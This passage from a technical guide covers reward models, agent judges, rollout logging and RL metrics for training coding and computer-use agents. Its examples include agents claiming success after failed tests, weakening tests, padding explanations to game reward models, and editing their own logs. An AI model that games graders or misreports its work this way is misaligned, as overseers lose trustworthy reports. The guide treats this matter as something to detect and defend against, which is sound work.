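For the login bug, the team could take 200 repairs and pad each explanation without changing the code. It would then take the same original repairs and reopen the password-reset route in the code without changing the explanations. If padding raises the average score by 0.9 and reopening the route lowers it by 0.6, the policy can gain more reward by padding its explanation than by closing that route. The team needs both measurements because it can't judge whether 0.9 is a large increase without knowing how much a real fault lowers the score.

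The team can make similar edits to agent transcripts, such as replacing an honest final message ("the reset test still fails") with a claim of success while leaving every action and tool result unchanged. The reward model's verdict should not change. The team can also check that the verdict stays the same when it reorders the headings, removes comments from the code or swaps the order of two responses in a comparison.

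A reward model that rewards padding may still be usable with a correction. *Rufus-Air* subtracts a penalty proportional to length while training against a public reward model. The penalty has to be large enough to cancel the measured bonus for padding, but a penalty larger than that would punish repairs that need a long explanation.

### Whether benchmark scores predict the trained policy

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. In every area except ties, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts come from real users and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Models that led the original RewardBench score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2.

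Benchmark scores predict well how reward models perform in one use, *best-of-N* sampling, where a language model writes N answers and the reward model chooses one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on sets of 16 answers and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen answers.

For reinforcement learning, a low benchmark score is a reason to reject a reward model, but above a modest level a higher score does little to predict how good the resulting policy will be. The same team tested 17 reward models using the algorithm PPO, starting with a policy that averaged 54.1 over nine tests. Leaving aside the reward models that were mismatched with the policy, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about the same level, near the 60.3 that direct preference optimisation reached. Some of the mismatched models had the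 highest benchmark scores. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models on the original RewardBench, higher scores were associated with worse training results.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some errors barely affect training and a few speed it up. In the paper's simplest setting, an update raises an output in proportion to its current probability times how far its reward exceeds the policy's average reward.

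Suppose 1% of rollouts fix every code path that allows an empty password and deserve a reward of 1, 30% fix only the form and deserve 0.5, and the rest fail and deserve 0. The average reward is 0.16. The push towards each kind of fix is its frequency times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 for the full fix and 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 for the partial one, about twelve times as strong. The policy will first learn to make partial fixes and may keep making them for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave partial fixes 0 would be less accurate on a benchmark, but it would move the policy towards the full fix straight away.

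The example assumes that learning one repair doesn't help with the other. If it does help, as it may here, the policy is less likely to get stuck at the partial repair. Shang and colleagues found that partial credit could hurt or help when they trained a small model to satisfy two formatting rules. When each rule earned half a point, the policy sometimes learned only the easier one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both led it to learn both. In other cases, partial credit worked where all-or-nothing reward failed.

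In one set of experiments, four small policies were each trained with 13 reward models. Ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of which reward model worked best. A version of accuracy that ignores errors on responses scoring below the policy's average was usually a better predictor, but its correlation with the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4. The experiments used another reward model as the true measure of quality, so part of the weak correlation may reflect that model's quirks.

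Checking a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts may better predict the quality of a policy trained with it. Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B with Qwen3-14B, two judges that scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. They trained the same policy with each judge, and the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Across all their reward models, verdict accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's quality, depending on the benchmark. The correlation was 0.92 to 0.96 when a verdict counted as accurate only if the reason for it was also sound.

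That contrast depends heavily on the one collapse. The paper lists full policy results for six other reward models, and among those the correlations on HelpSteer3 work out at about 0.81 for verdicts and 0.90 for verdicts with sound reasons. The second correlation is still higher, but six models are too few to measure the advantage. The evidence is stronger that ordinary accuracy did not predict the collapse. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models fit individual users' preferences, also reports that its scores correlate more closely with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

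The most direct acceptance test is a short training run. *EnGRICH* gives a good design for this. Each candidate reward model trains the same starting policy for 100 steps, with the same prompts and settings. The reward models stay fixed, and evaluators not used in training assess the resulting policies. For the login agent, those evaluators could be hidden tests and engineers who read a sample of the repairs. A short run will expose a reward model that the policy can exploit quickly, but not one that loses accuracy more slowly as the policy moves away from the labelled data.

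### Judges of whole runs

Judging a long record of actions is harder than comparing two answers. Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges on the 1,019 computer-use runs that annotators labelled for OSReward. Each judge received the written history of the run and, by default, the last five screenshots. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate at 89.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 89.5%.

On the 284 hardest runs, mostly ones annotators had disagreed on, the best judge reached 69.7% and the average was 52%. Failures made up 70% of these runs, so a judge that rejected every run would have matched the best one. *Balanced accuracy* avoids this problem by averaging the share of successes accepted and the share of failures caught. By this measure, a judge that rejects every run scores 50% and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 69.7%.

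Every judge's main fault was accepting unfinished tasks as complete, and these *false successes* made up two-thirds of all errors. One small open model, Qwen3-VL-30B, accepted 98.8% of the hard successes but caught only 1.5% of the hard failures. Newer judges may well score higher, but it is worth checking whether their errors are also mostly false successes.

The agent's own account seems to be the cause. Removing the text of its reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts, while selecting different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. A failed run that ends with a confident claim of success is therefore likely to pass.

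False successes do more damage in training than you would expect from the judge's accuracy. Suppose a policy succeeds in 20% of its rollouts, and the judge accepts 91.1% of successes and catches 88.9% of failures, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on the full set. The judge would reward 18.2% of all rollouts correctly and 8.9% wrongly, so about a third of the rewarded rollouts would be failures. With Claude Opus 4.8's rates on the hard set, 63% of the rewarded rollouts would be failures.

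Repeating the judgement does not fix this. Rerunning the same judge on the same input, with some randomness in its output, changed 6% to 9% of verdicts. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the noise still matters because reinforcement learning uses each verdict separately.

Cost is the other obstacle. Sun and colleagues calculate that a modest training run of 200 updates needs 51,200 verdicts. Using GPT-5.5 for all of them would cost roughly $2,300, and using Claude Opus 4.8 would cost roughly $4,000. They therefore trained two open judges, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B. With the smaller one, the same number of verdicts would cost about $68.

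Several strong judges labeled the training runs. The team kept only the runs on which these judges were nearly unanimous, about 85% of the total, and trained the new judges to reproduce both the verdict and the reasoning. A second stage used reinforcement learning on false successes that the model had judged correctly only some of the time.

| Judge | Accuracy, full set | Accuracy, hard set | Hard failures caught |
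|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 76.7% | 39.4% | 14.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 60.2% | 57.6% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 62.7% | 60.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% |

OS-Shepherd, the small judge, improved most where the untrained model was weakest. It also caught more failures than general Qwen judges did on two of three outside benchmarks, but it still accepts about four in ten hard failures. The agreement filter cannot remove mistakes that all the labelling judges share, so some false successes probably remain in the training data. A team could use OS-Shepherd for most rollouts and send a sample of the ones it accepts to a stronger judge or a person.

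### Checking tests and the judges of web pages

Test suites also need to be checked before use, because they can accept a wrong repair or reject a correct one. *The Verification Horizon* filters bug-fix tasks with a judge that explores each repository, runs commands and reads the tests. The judge's harder question is whether the tests match the instruction. Giving it worked examples raised precision on this question from 73% to 79%. Also giving it the correct patch raised recall from 79% to 87% but lowered precision to 76%.

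There were far more faulty tasks among those the policy never solved than among those it often solved. A team that keeps unsolved tasks because they look challenging may therefore be collecting faulty ones. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three software benchmarks and left the third about the same.

The Qwen Team compared static judges, which score a web page from its code and screenshots, with an *interactive judge*, which tests the page by operating it. The interactive judge first writes a full list of actions, such as filling in a form and pressing a button. A browser carries them out and records what happens, and the judge scores the recording against a rubric. With the static judges, the policy learned to raise its score by writing more and more styling code and JavaScript. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

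The interactive judge still receives the source code, so the team should keep measuring length. Its action list is fixed in advance, so a page that opens an unexpected dialogue can disrupt the rest of the test. In a separate trial, the judge picked the best of four pages for each task, and training on those pages raised the policy's score in human evaluation from 78 to 84. The trial didn't train a comparison policy on pages picked by a static judge, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from interaction.

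The right test for a judge also depends on how the team will use it. Reinforcement learning needs a judge that ranks candidates correctly and gives a useful spread of scores, whereas data filtering mainly needs one that keeps bad programs out. When judging whole programs, Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best of up to four candidates in 67.3% of tasks, compared with 54.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the programs that DeepSeek V4 Pro rated 8 or higher passed slightly more of their tests on average than those Qwen 3.7 Plus rated 8 or higher.

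### What to version together

Scores can be compared over time only if everything that produced them stays the same. The Qwen Team wrote five versions of the instructions for its whole-program evaluator. The evaluator chose the best program on 57.9% of tasks with the first version and 67.4% with the fourth, but only 59.6% with the fifth, which added more rules. That drop could be partly chance, since there were only about 100 tasks, but it is reason enough to test a longer prompt before using it. In the web-page work, a stricter prompt lowered the scores without changing the ranking of models. Switching to that prompt halfway through training would look like a sudden drop in the policy's quality.

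One version number should therefore cover:

- the reward model's or judge's weights, and its sampling settings;
- the prompt, the rubric and the code that extracts the verdict;
- the constants for score normalisation and any length penalty;
- the tests and the environment image in which they run;
- the label set and the annotation guidelines behind it.

Before replacing a grader, the team can score a fixed set of several hundred rollouts with both the old and new versions. It should read the rollouts where the two scores differ most and record the average shift in score, so that anyone reading the training curves later can tell a change in the grader from a change in the policy.

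### Which fields each grader can read

Many of the faults above come from a grader reading something that should not affect its verdict, or missing something that should.

| Grader | What it needs | What to withhold | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | The repaired code and a clean copy of the tests | The agent's changes to the tests | Submit a patch that only weakens a test; it should fail |
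| Reward model for repairs | The bug report and the patch | Checkpoint names and other graders' scores | Change the checkpoint name; the score should stay the same |
| Judge of whole runs | Actions, tool results and screens | The agent's closing claim, at least on a second reading | Reverse the claim; the verdict should stay the same |
| Judge of web pages | The rubric and recorded behaviour | Source code, where the rubric doesn't need it | Add unused styling code; the score should not rise |

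Sun and colleagues found that removing the agent's reasoning but keeping its actions lowered judges' accuracy by 1.8 points, far less than removing both. That loss may be acceptable if hiding the reasoning stops the policy from earning reward by writing persuasively.

Software may cut the record of a long run to fit the judge's context window, and the team may not notice. If the software keeps only the end, the judge of the login run would receive the agent's report of success at step 30 but not the failed reset test at step 15. To catch this, the team can put a different nonsense word in each field and at several points in a long run, then check which of the words appear in the text the judge receives. The team should repeat the check whenever the harness changes, because a renamed field can arrive empty while the judge still returns scores.

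## Recording agent rollouts for training and audit

The harness can shorten the policy's input during a run, just as other software can shorten the judge's. When a conversation outgrows the model's context window, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, which is called *context compaction*. It may also drop old tool results or rewrite the system prompt. The harness's log can still contain the full history, so a team that trains on the log may teach the policy to respond to prompts it never received.

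Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Roller*, describe an open-source system that records runs from eight harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. They separate three records of one rollout:

- the session log, which lists events in the harness's own format;
- the model calls, each made up of the request as sent and the response that came back;
- the training record, a list of messages with marks showing which responses the policy will learn from.

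### A summary in the middle of a run

A team can build one training record from several calls as long as each request simply continues the one before. *Roller* calls such a stretch an *append-only window*. If xᵢ is the request in call i, yᵢ the response, oᵢ the tool results and uᵢ any new user message, every call in the window except the last must satisfy

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + yᵢ + oᵢ + uᵢ,

where + means joining the messages end to end.

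Here is the login bug example, shortened to four calls. S is the system prompt, U is the bug report, A is a response, O is a tool result, and Σ is the harness's summary.

| Call | Request sent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S, U | A1: opens the login form and the password-reset code |
| 2 | S, U, A1, O1 | A2: edits the form |
| 3 | S, Σ, A2, O2 | A3: opens the reset code again |
| 4 | S, Σ, A2, O2, A3, O3 | A4: edits the reset code |

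Calls 1 and 2 form one window, and calls 3 and 4 form another. If the summary leaves out the contents of the reset code, reopening that file at A3 is sensible. But in a naive replay of the log, A3 follows S, U, A1, O1, A2 and O2, so the reset code is already in the context, and training would teach the policy to reread files that are already there.

The correct export has two records. The first trains the policy on A1 and A2. The second starts with S, Σ, A2 and O2 and trains the policy on A3 and A4. A2 appears in both records, but the policy should train on it only in the first. Roller stores the length of each window's first prompt as the position where learning may begin. In the second record, A3 is at that position, which is 4 counting from zero.

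The export then turns this position into a *loss mask*, which marks the tokens the policy is trained on. The mask always excludes user messages and tool results. If it included tool results, the policy would learn to write test output instead of running the tests.

Roller starts a new window when the log shows a compaction, when the tool definitions change, or when a request no longer extends the previous one. If it did not capture enough requests to rebuild the windows, it does not export a training record. If the team wants to train the model to write summaries, as Cursor does with Composer 2, the call that wrote the summary needs its own record.

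Per-message records also let a team remove bad parts of useful runs. In 23,235 messages from a teacher model, the median reasoning passage had 182 characters, but 3% had about 60,000 or more. Degenerate reasoning occurred in only 3.4% of messages but in 75.5% of runs, so discarding every affected run would have wasted most of the data.

The evidence that removing long reasoning improves the trained model is weak. In the paper's summary, a slide-making score rises from 9.40 to 9.62, but 9.40 was the score before any training on these runs. Removing passages above 12,000 characters gave 9.28 and removing those above 2,000 gave 9.62, but on animation tasks the 12,000-character cutoff scored higher. Each score came from only 20 tasks.

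### An audit of 196 configurations

Liu, Yang and colleagues tested seven harnesses with seven models at four reasoning levels: off, low, high and max. In each combination, the agent had to write a marker to a file, read it back and repeat it. A combination fully passed only if the agent completed the task, the recorded requests showed the right reasoning level, and the run produced a usable training record.

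Of the 196 combinations, 82 passed. In 23, the requests did not establish the exact level, and in eight the evidence contradicted the level the team had asked for. Another 51 timed out or failed during execution, and the system rejected 28 before they started because the harness did not support the level. The remaining four had other problems with the task or the training format.

In seven of the eight conflicts, the model produced visible reasoning although the team had turned reasoning off. In the eighth, the team requested low effort from DeepSeek V4 Flash, but the OpenClaw harness sent all three requests with the level set to high. The agent still completed the task, so the error wasn't visible in the result. In a real training set, that run would have been labeled "low" effort despite being produced at a high setting.

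Roller kept all eight out of the training data. It wrote 106 training records, 24 more than there were full passes, because it accepts runs whose reasoning level it cannot verify. A team that trains a model to obey reasoning levels should exclude those runs too. The audit tried each combination once, on a very easy task, so it shows that such errors happen but not how common they are in longer work.

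### What to record

| Field | Example for the login bug | Failure it helps to diagnose |
|---|---|---|
| Task and environment version | Repository commit, test version, container image ID | A score that moved because the tests or packages changed |
| Harness version and settings | Release number, tool definitions, requested reasoning level | New behaviour after a harness update |
| Requests as sent | Full prompt and settings for each call | Missing context; a rewritten setting |
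| Policy version at each step | Version 212 to step 8, then 213 | Training on stale data |
| Token IDs | The exact numbers the model read and wrote | Text that splits into different tokens during training |
| Log probabilities | −1.61 for a token chosen with probability 0.2 | Disagreement between the generation and training software |
| Loss mask | 1 for the agent's edit, 0 for the test output | Learning from tool results, or from one response twice |
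| Tool calls and results | Command, exit code, duration, output | A broken tool mistaken for a bad decision |
| Grader inputs and outputs | Patch, grader version, result of each test, judge's reasons | A wrong reward |
| Reason for stopping | Finished, token limit, timeout, cancelled | Cut-off work graded as bad work |
| Sub-agent links | Which helper searched the code, and when its answer arrived | Blaming an agent for ignoring facts it never received |
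| Use in training | Update 213, or the reason for exclusion | Whole types of rollout missing from the data |

The harness version matters because changing the harness can affect results as much as changing the model. *Roller* cites figures in which GPT-5 solved 33.9% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with one harness and 49.6% with another. Before the first rollout, Roller writes the versions and settings to a lock file, along with a SHA-256 digest of each task's files, which is a short code that changes if any byte of the files changes. If someone resumes the run with different inputs for an existing task, the system stops and lists the differences.

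Tool results can reveal faults that don't show up in the scores. In two 60-task benchmark runs, all 131 web searches failed because of a missing setting, yet the graders still returned scores. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) describes a small research agent whose developers use status codes, response times and error messages to separate such faults from the model's own mistakes. They either drop the affected failures from training or give them a neutral reward.

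They also exclude failures caused by malformed tool calls, a practice that backfired for Cursor. A team should at least store the excluded rollouts with the reason for each exclusion, so it can count them and put them back.

The grader fields must distinguish a score of zero from a missing score. On QwenClawBench, a set of 100 agent tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 59.26 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 46.52, with each invalid rollout counted as zero. GLM-5.2 had 282 valid rollouts out of 300, and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 245. Averaged over valid rollouts only, the scores are about 63.0 and 57.0, so invalid rollouts account for roughly half of the 12.7-point gap.

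Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model for coding and agent work, describes a similar problem in training. A judge reviews solutions that have passed the tests, and if it cannot be reached after several tries, the rollout fails. This keeps unreviewed work from earning a reward. But unless the failure is recorded as "judge unavailable", an outage will look like a sudden drop in the policy's ability.

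Sub-agent links need more than one timestamp. Suppose the login agent asks a helper to find every password check, and the helper finds the reset route just after the main agent has sent its next request. The main agent has not yet read the helper's answer. Roller therefore records separately that a helper started, that it delivered a result, and that the result appeared in a later request. It matches calls to agents by identifier, never by time or similar wording, which would be unreliable when several helpers run at once.

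### Exact tokens and changing policies

Storing a run as text loses the exact sequence of tokens the model generated, which reinforcement learning needs. A model may generate "password" as two tokens, "pass" and "word", while the tokenizer encodes the finished text as a single token. The trainer would then adjust the probability of a token the model never generated.

*ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by passing token IDs and log probabilities unchanged from generation to training. When it builds the next prompt, it reuses the token IDs of earlier responses and tokenizes only the new messages.

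The policy can also change during a rollout. Long runs finish at very different times, so many teams keep generating while the trainer updates the weights. *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pauses an unfinished rollout, loads the new weights, and continues from the same point. In the login example, version 212 might misread the code at step 6 and version 213 might make the edit at step 9. Bai and colleagues save each token's log probability as the model generates it, and the trainer later compares it with the token's log probability under the current policy. They discard samples that lag too many versions behind.

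The version number alone would not be enough to recover those probabilities. When Beam's servers load new weights in the middle of a response, they keep the intermediate results that the old weights computed for the earlier text. The new weights then use those results to generate the rest of the response, so loading either version afterwards would not reproduce it exactly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* instead uses version records to find out why data is stale. The largest source of staleness was the difference between rollouts sampled as a group for the same task, which a shorter queue before training would not have removed.

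Beam is also a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Small numerical differences can cause the training software to select different experts than the generation software did, so Beam's developers record the experts selected during generation and reuse those selections in training.

### Trace stores and rollout services

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory on models for scientific work, describes two data stores. The Replay Buffer holds the actions, observations, rewards and judges' notes. The Rollout Trace Store holds the token IDs, loss labels, log probabilities and expert choices. A session number and a segment number link the two stores, so an engineer who finds the bad decision at step 6 can look up the tokens that produced it. Developers can also change the task software without changing the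 token format.

The Trace Store keeps each session as a tree. Each new message or response becomes a node attached to the history it continues. If the harness inserts a summary, the new request branches off from the old one after their shared system prompt. To build a training example, the software reads one path from root to leaf, which preserves the context the model had.

The tree also saves space. If a rollout has 25 calls that each add 2,000 tokens, the final history has 50,000 tokens, but storing the whole history after every call would take 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 25) = 650,000, or 13 times as many. Roller's option to save complete requests stores this repeated history. By default, Roller deletes the temporary request log after conversion.

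Rollouts and training also need different machines. Rollouts spend much of their time waiting for containers, tools and tests, while training keeps its processors busy. Zhang and colleagues run rollouts as a separate web service, which receives a task from the trainer and returns a finished trajectory with its reward. Separate groups of workers prepare the environment, run the agent and grade the result, so a slow test suite does not hold up other agents.

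This lets the team enforce complete records in one place. Each stage has its own error handler, so a rollout that crashes still returns a structured result. The time limit counts only active work, so a timeout in the log means the rollout itself ran too long, not that it waited in a long queue.

The trainer can also cancel rollouts it no longer needs. In one test, throughput fell from 0.37 to 0.30 tasks per second without cancellation. But cancelled rollouts tend to be slow ones, so a log that omits them would make the agent's runs look shorter than they are.

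### Interchange formats

Three public formats cover different parts of this record. OpenTelemetry is a widely used system for monitoring software, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extend it to agents. A *span* is a timed operation, such as running an agent or calling a tool, and can contain other spans. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* stores a whole run as a file of numbered steps. *Agent Data Protocol* (Song, Ramaneti and colleagues, 2025) converts existing datasets to a common format, in which each run is a sequence of actions and observations.

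| | OpenTelemetry | Harbor's ATIF | Agent Data Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best use | Watching live systems | Exchanging and replaying whole runs | Combining datasets for supervised training |
| Message text | Off unless the team turns it on | Included | Included |
| Tokens | Counts | Counts, with optional IDs and log probabilities | No fields for IDs or log probabilities |
| Model version | Model and agent version for each operation | Model name for each step | Only in free-form notes |
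| Main drawback | Still under development | Optional fields may be empty | Cannot restore the original prompts exactly |

ATIF comes closest to what reinforcement learning needs. It added fields for response token IDs in version 1.3 and for prompt token IDs in version 1.4. Harbor supplies a validator that checks, among other things, that steps are in sequence and that tool results refer to real calls. A file can pass the validator without any token IDs, so a training team needs its own stricter check.

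The format has kept changing, so each file should state which version it uses. The independent *atif* package on PyPI implements version 1.8 and includes sub-agents' trajectories, while code from the Go programming language project (Go, 2026) has a field that refers to a continued trajectory.

An ATIF file contains only part of a run's output. Transluce, which offers a tool for importing such runs, describes a Harbor directory that holds the agent's files, the verifier's files, the configuration and the result. Copying only the trajectory would omit the verifier's files. NVIDIA's *Advanced Guide* explains that the company's ATIF exporter holds events in memory until someone requests the file, so a crash before then could lose those events.

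Song and colleagues used the Agent Data Protocol, a common format, to bring together 13 datasets for three agent frameworks. This requires 16 converters, instead of the 39 needed to convert each dataset separately for each framework. The combined data contains 1.3 million trajectories, but about 83% come from one synthetic dataset that averages 1.3 rounds per trajectory, so the total overstates the amount of long agent work.

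Their converter also rewrites each run for a different harness, with new system prompts and tool formats. As with a naive replay, the model learns from prompts that did not exist in the original run. That can be acceptable for imitation, which aims to teach useful actions in the new harness. Reinforcement learning has to credit the choices the policy actually made, so a team should keep its own token-level records and treat all three formats as exports.

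### How much space it takes

A token ID and a log probability take four bytes each, so a rollout of 50,000 tokens needs 50,000 × 8 bytes, or 0.4 MB. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a total of more than 80 million rollouts across twelve production jobs. At 50,000 tokens each, they would need about 32 TB, not counting text and images, which a company that can train such a model can afford to store.

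Other fields can be much larger. Beam has 256 experts, so one byte can identify each expert chosen for a token. If each token used eight experts in each of 49 layers, the choices would take 392 bytes per token, or 19.6 MB per rollout and about 1,570 TB in all. The team can delete them once the trainer has used the rollout. Screenshots are harder to discard. Forty images of 200 KB each add 8 MB to a computer-use run, 20 times as much as its token IDs and log probabilities.

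A team can keep scores, versions and stopping reasons for every rollout. It can keep full traces for only a random 1%, plus every rollout that a monitor or engineer has flagged. For 80 million rollouts, the random sample would be 800,000 rollouts, or 0.32 TB of token data. The team needs this sample to see ordinary behaviour, because flagged rollouts alone are not representative.

After some crashes, Beam's system returns to an earlier checkpoint and may regenerate the rollouts produced after that checkpoint. Unless the log marks the discarded rollouts, an auditor may examine some that never influenced the final model.

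### Secrets, access and tampering

If an agent prints its environment variables while debugging, any password stored there ends up in the tool result, the next request to the model and perhaps the training data. The safest precaution is to give sandboxes only invented user accounts and short-lived credentials that work nowhere else.

Anyone with the tokenizer can recover a secret that was removed from the text if its token IDs are still stored. If those IDs are replaced, the recorded log probabilities of all later tokens no longer match the sequence, because they depended on the original IDs. The simplest solution is to delete the affected part from every store and exclude everything after it in that window from training.

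*Roller* leaves authorisation headers out of its request logs and masks credentials in its lock file. When it prepares a dataset for publication, it replaces user names, home directories and account identifiers, and lists doubtful matches for a person to review. A scan of the audit's files found no readable credentials, but the task involved writing one short marker, so the result is weak evidence about runs on a customer's code.

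When the agent reads private files as background, Roller can keep their full contents, only a digest, or nothing. A digest lets a team check that a file hasn't changed without keeping a copy. It protects a single email address less well, because someone could compute the digests of many known addresses and look for a match. OpenTelemetry leaves out message text by default. This is a good choice for customer deployments, where a team can turn recording on for users who have agreed to it.

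Most engineers need only scores and charts, so the team can give full traces only to the people who debug or audit runs. Access to hidden tests and grader prompts should be tighter, because a copy in a shared trace can end up in the next training set. The agent's sandbox should have no access to the trace store, since graded solutions would help the agent cheat far more than leftover version history does.

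Personal data needs a deletion date and an index that shows which traces contain each user's data. Deletion has to cover the log and any copies in the annotation queue, the training file and the exported dataset.

An agent with a command line may be able to edit a log in its own container, so a request log written by a proxy outside the container is stronger evidence. The proxy's log still shows only what reached the model provider, which may shorten or reroute a request internally. A team that runs its own model can avoid this problem by recording token IDs on the server.

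To detect later changes, the team can link the records in a chain. If dₙ is the digest of rollout n and H is the function that computes digests, each new link is

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, dₙ).

Changing an old rollout changes its digest and every link after it. The team has to copy the latest link regularly to a system that the trace store's administrators cannot edit, or someone could alter a rollout and recompute the chain. Because the chain contains only digests, the remaining records will still verify if the team deletes a user's trace but keeps its digest, dₙ.

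## Reading the metrics of a reinforcement learning run

Most teams watch the reward chart first. A rising reward can mean that the policy is improving, or that it is producing more responses that the reward model scores too highly.

Each training update can make the policy's responses less like the labelled ones. Suppose one in 1,000 labelled repairs for a login bug changed the test files. The reward model could misjudge all of them and still predict held-out labels accurately. If it scores them too highly, training makes such repairs more common, and by the time they make up a fifth of all rollouts, a fifth of the rewards are wrong.

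Collecting more labels on the old policy's responses may not make the reward model accurate on the current policy's responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model usually can't reproduce human judgement exactly, so training fits it to the responses in its training data. Even with unlimited labels on the old policy's responses, a different reward model would generally fit the current policy's responses better.

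### KL divergence and how to estimate it

*KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved. For a prompt x,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where the sum covers every possible response y, π is the current policy and π_ref is a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The result is zero when the two models are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

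Nobody can add up every possible response, so teams average over tokens that the policy actually produced. If r = π_ref/π for a sampled token, two common estimates are

- K1 = −ln r;
- K3 = (r − 1) − ln r.

Suppose the login agent can either run the reset test or stop. The reference model runs the test half the time and the current policy runs it 80% of the time, so the exact divergence is 0.19 nats. K1 is 0.47 when the agent runs the test and −0.92 when it stops. K3 is about 0.10 and 0.58 in the same two cases. Both average 0.19 over many samples, but K3 is never negative and varies less in this example.

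The divergence of a whole rollout is the sum over its tokens, but many charts show the average per token. A small average can add up to a large total in a long rollout. For example, an average of 0.002 nats over 5,000 tokens is a total of 10 nats.

KL divergence also serves as a penalty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), gives the standard objective as the average reward minus β times the divergence. If β is 0.05, a change that adds 10 nats of divergence has to raise the average reward by more than 0.5 to increase the objective.

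### Where the true reward peaks

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens when a policy is optimised too far against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive for this, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and used the large one to measure the "true" reward.

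With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward followed

- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling;
- R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the penalty. A higher β means overoptimisation starts sooner.

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, α − β ln d − β = 0, so the peak is at

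d = e^(α/β − 1),

where the reward is β times d.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20 nats. If β were 10% lower, the peak would be at 35 nats, so a KL limit copied from another run is a rough guide at best. But the curve is fairly flat near the top, so training to 35 nats on the original curve would lose only about 5% of the peak gain.

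The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it still fitted at 60,000. The divergence of best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats at 1,000 samples and 10 at 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold for very small divergences, because its slope becomes infinite at zero.

Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under different methods.

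Gao and colleagues also explain why the reward model's score can rise faster than true quality without a serious problem. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, selecting for high scores also selects for noise that raises the score. With a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 0.5 for noise, true quality rises by 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the rise in score. True quality never falls under these assumptions, so a growing gap between score and quality is weaker evidence of overoptimisation than a fall in quality.

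### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. With GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the balance between KL and win rate but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

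Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the number of labels. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. If the gain followed √(ln M) exactly, going from 50,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise it by only 3%.

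They tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain when the labels had no noise. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels. So the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates reinforcement learning, but no policy training and no human labels.

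### The dashboard

| Signal | What a change can reveal | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Reward beside an independent quality measure | Overoptimisation, if reward rises while quality falls | Whether both measures share a fault |
| Distribution of scores | A new cluster of high scores, perhaps from a shortcut | Whether the rollouts deserve those scores |
| Disagreement between graders | Responses unlike those used to build the graders | Which grader is right |
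| Length, in tokens and steps | Padding, loops or approaching instability | Whether harder tasks need longer work |
| Entropy | A policy settling on a few behaviours, or becoming erratic | Whether the behaviours that remain are good |
| KL from the starting model | How far the policy has moved | Whether the move helped |
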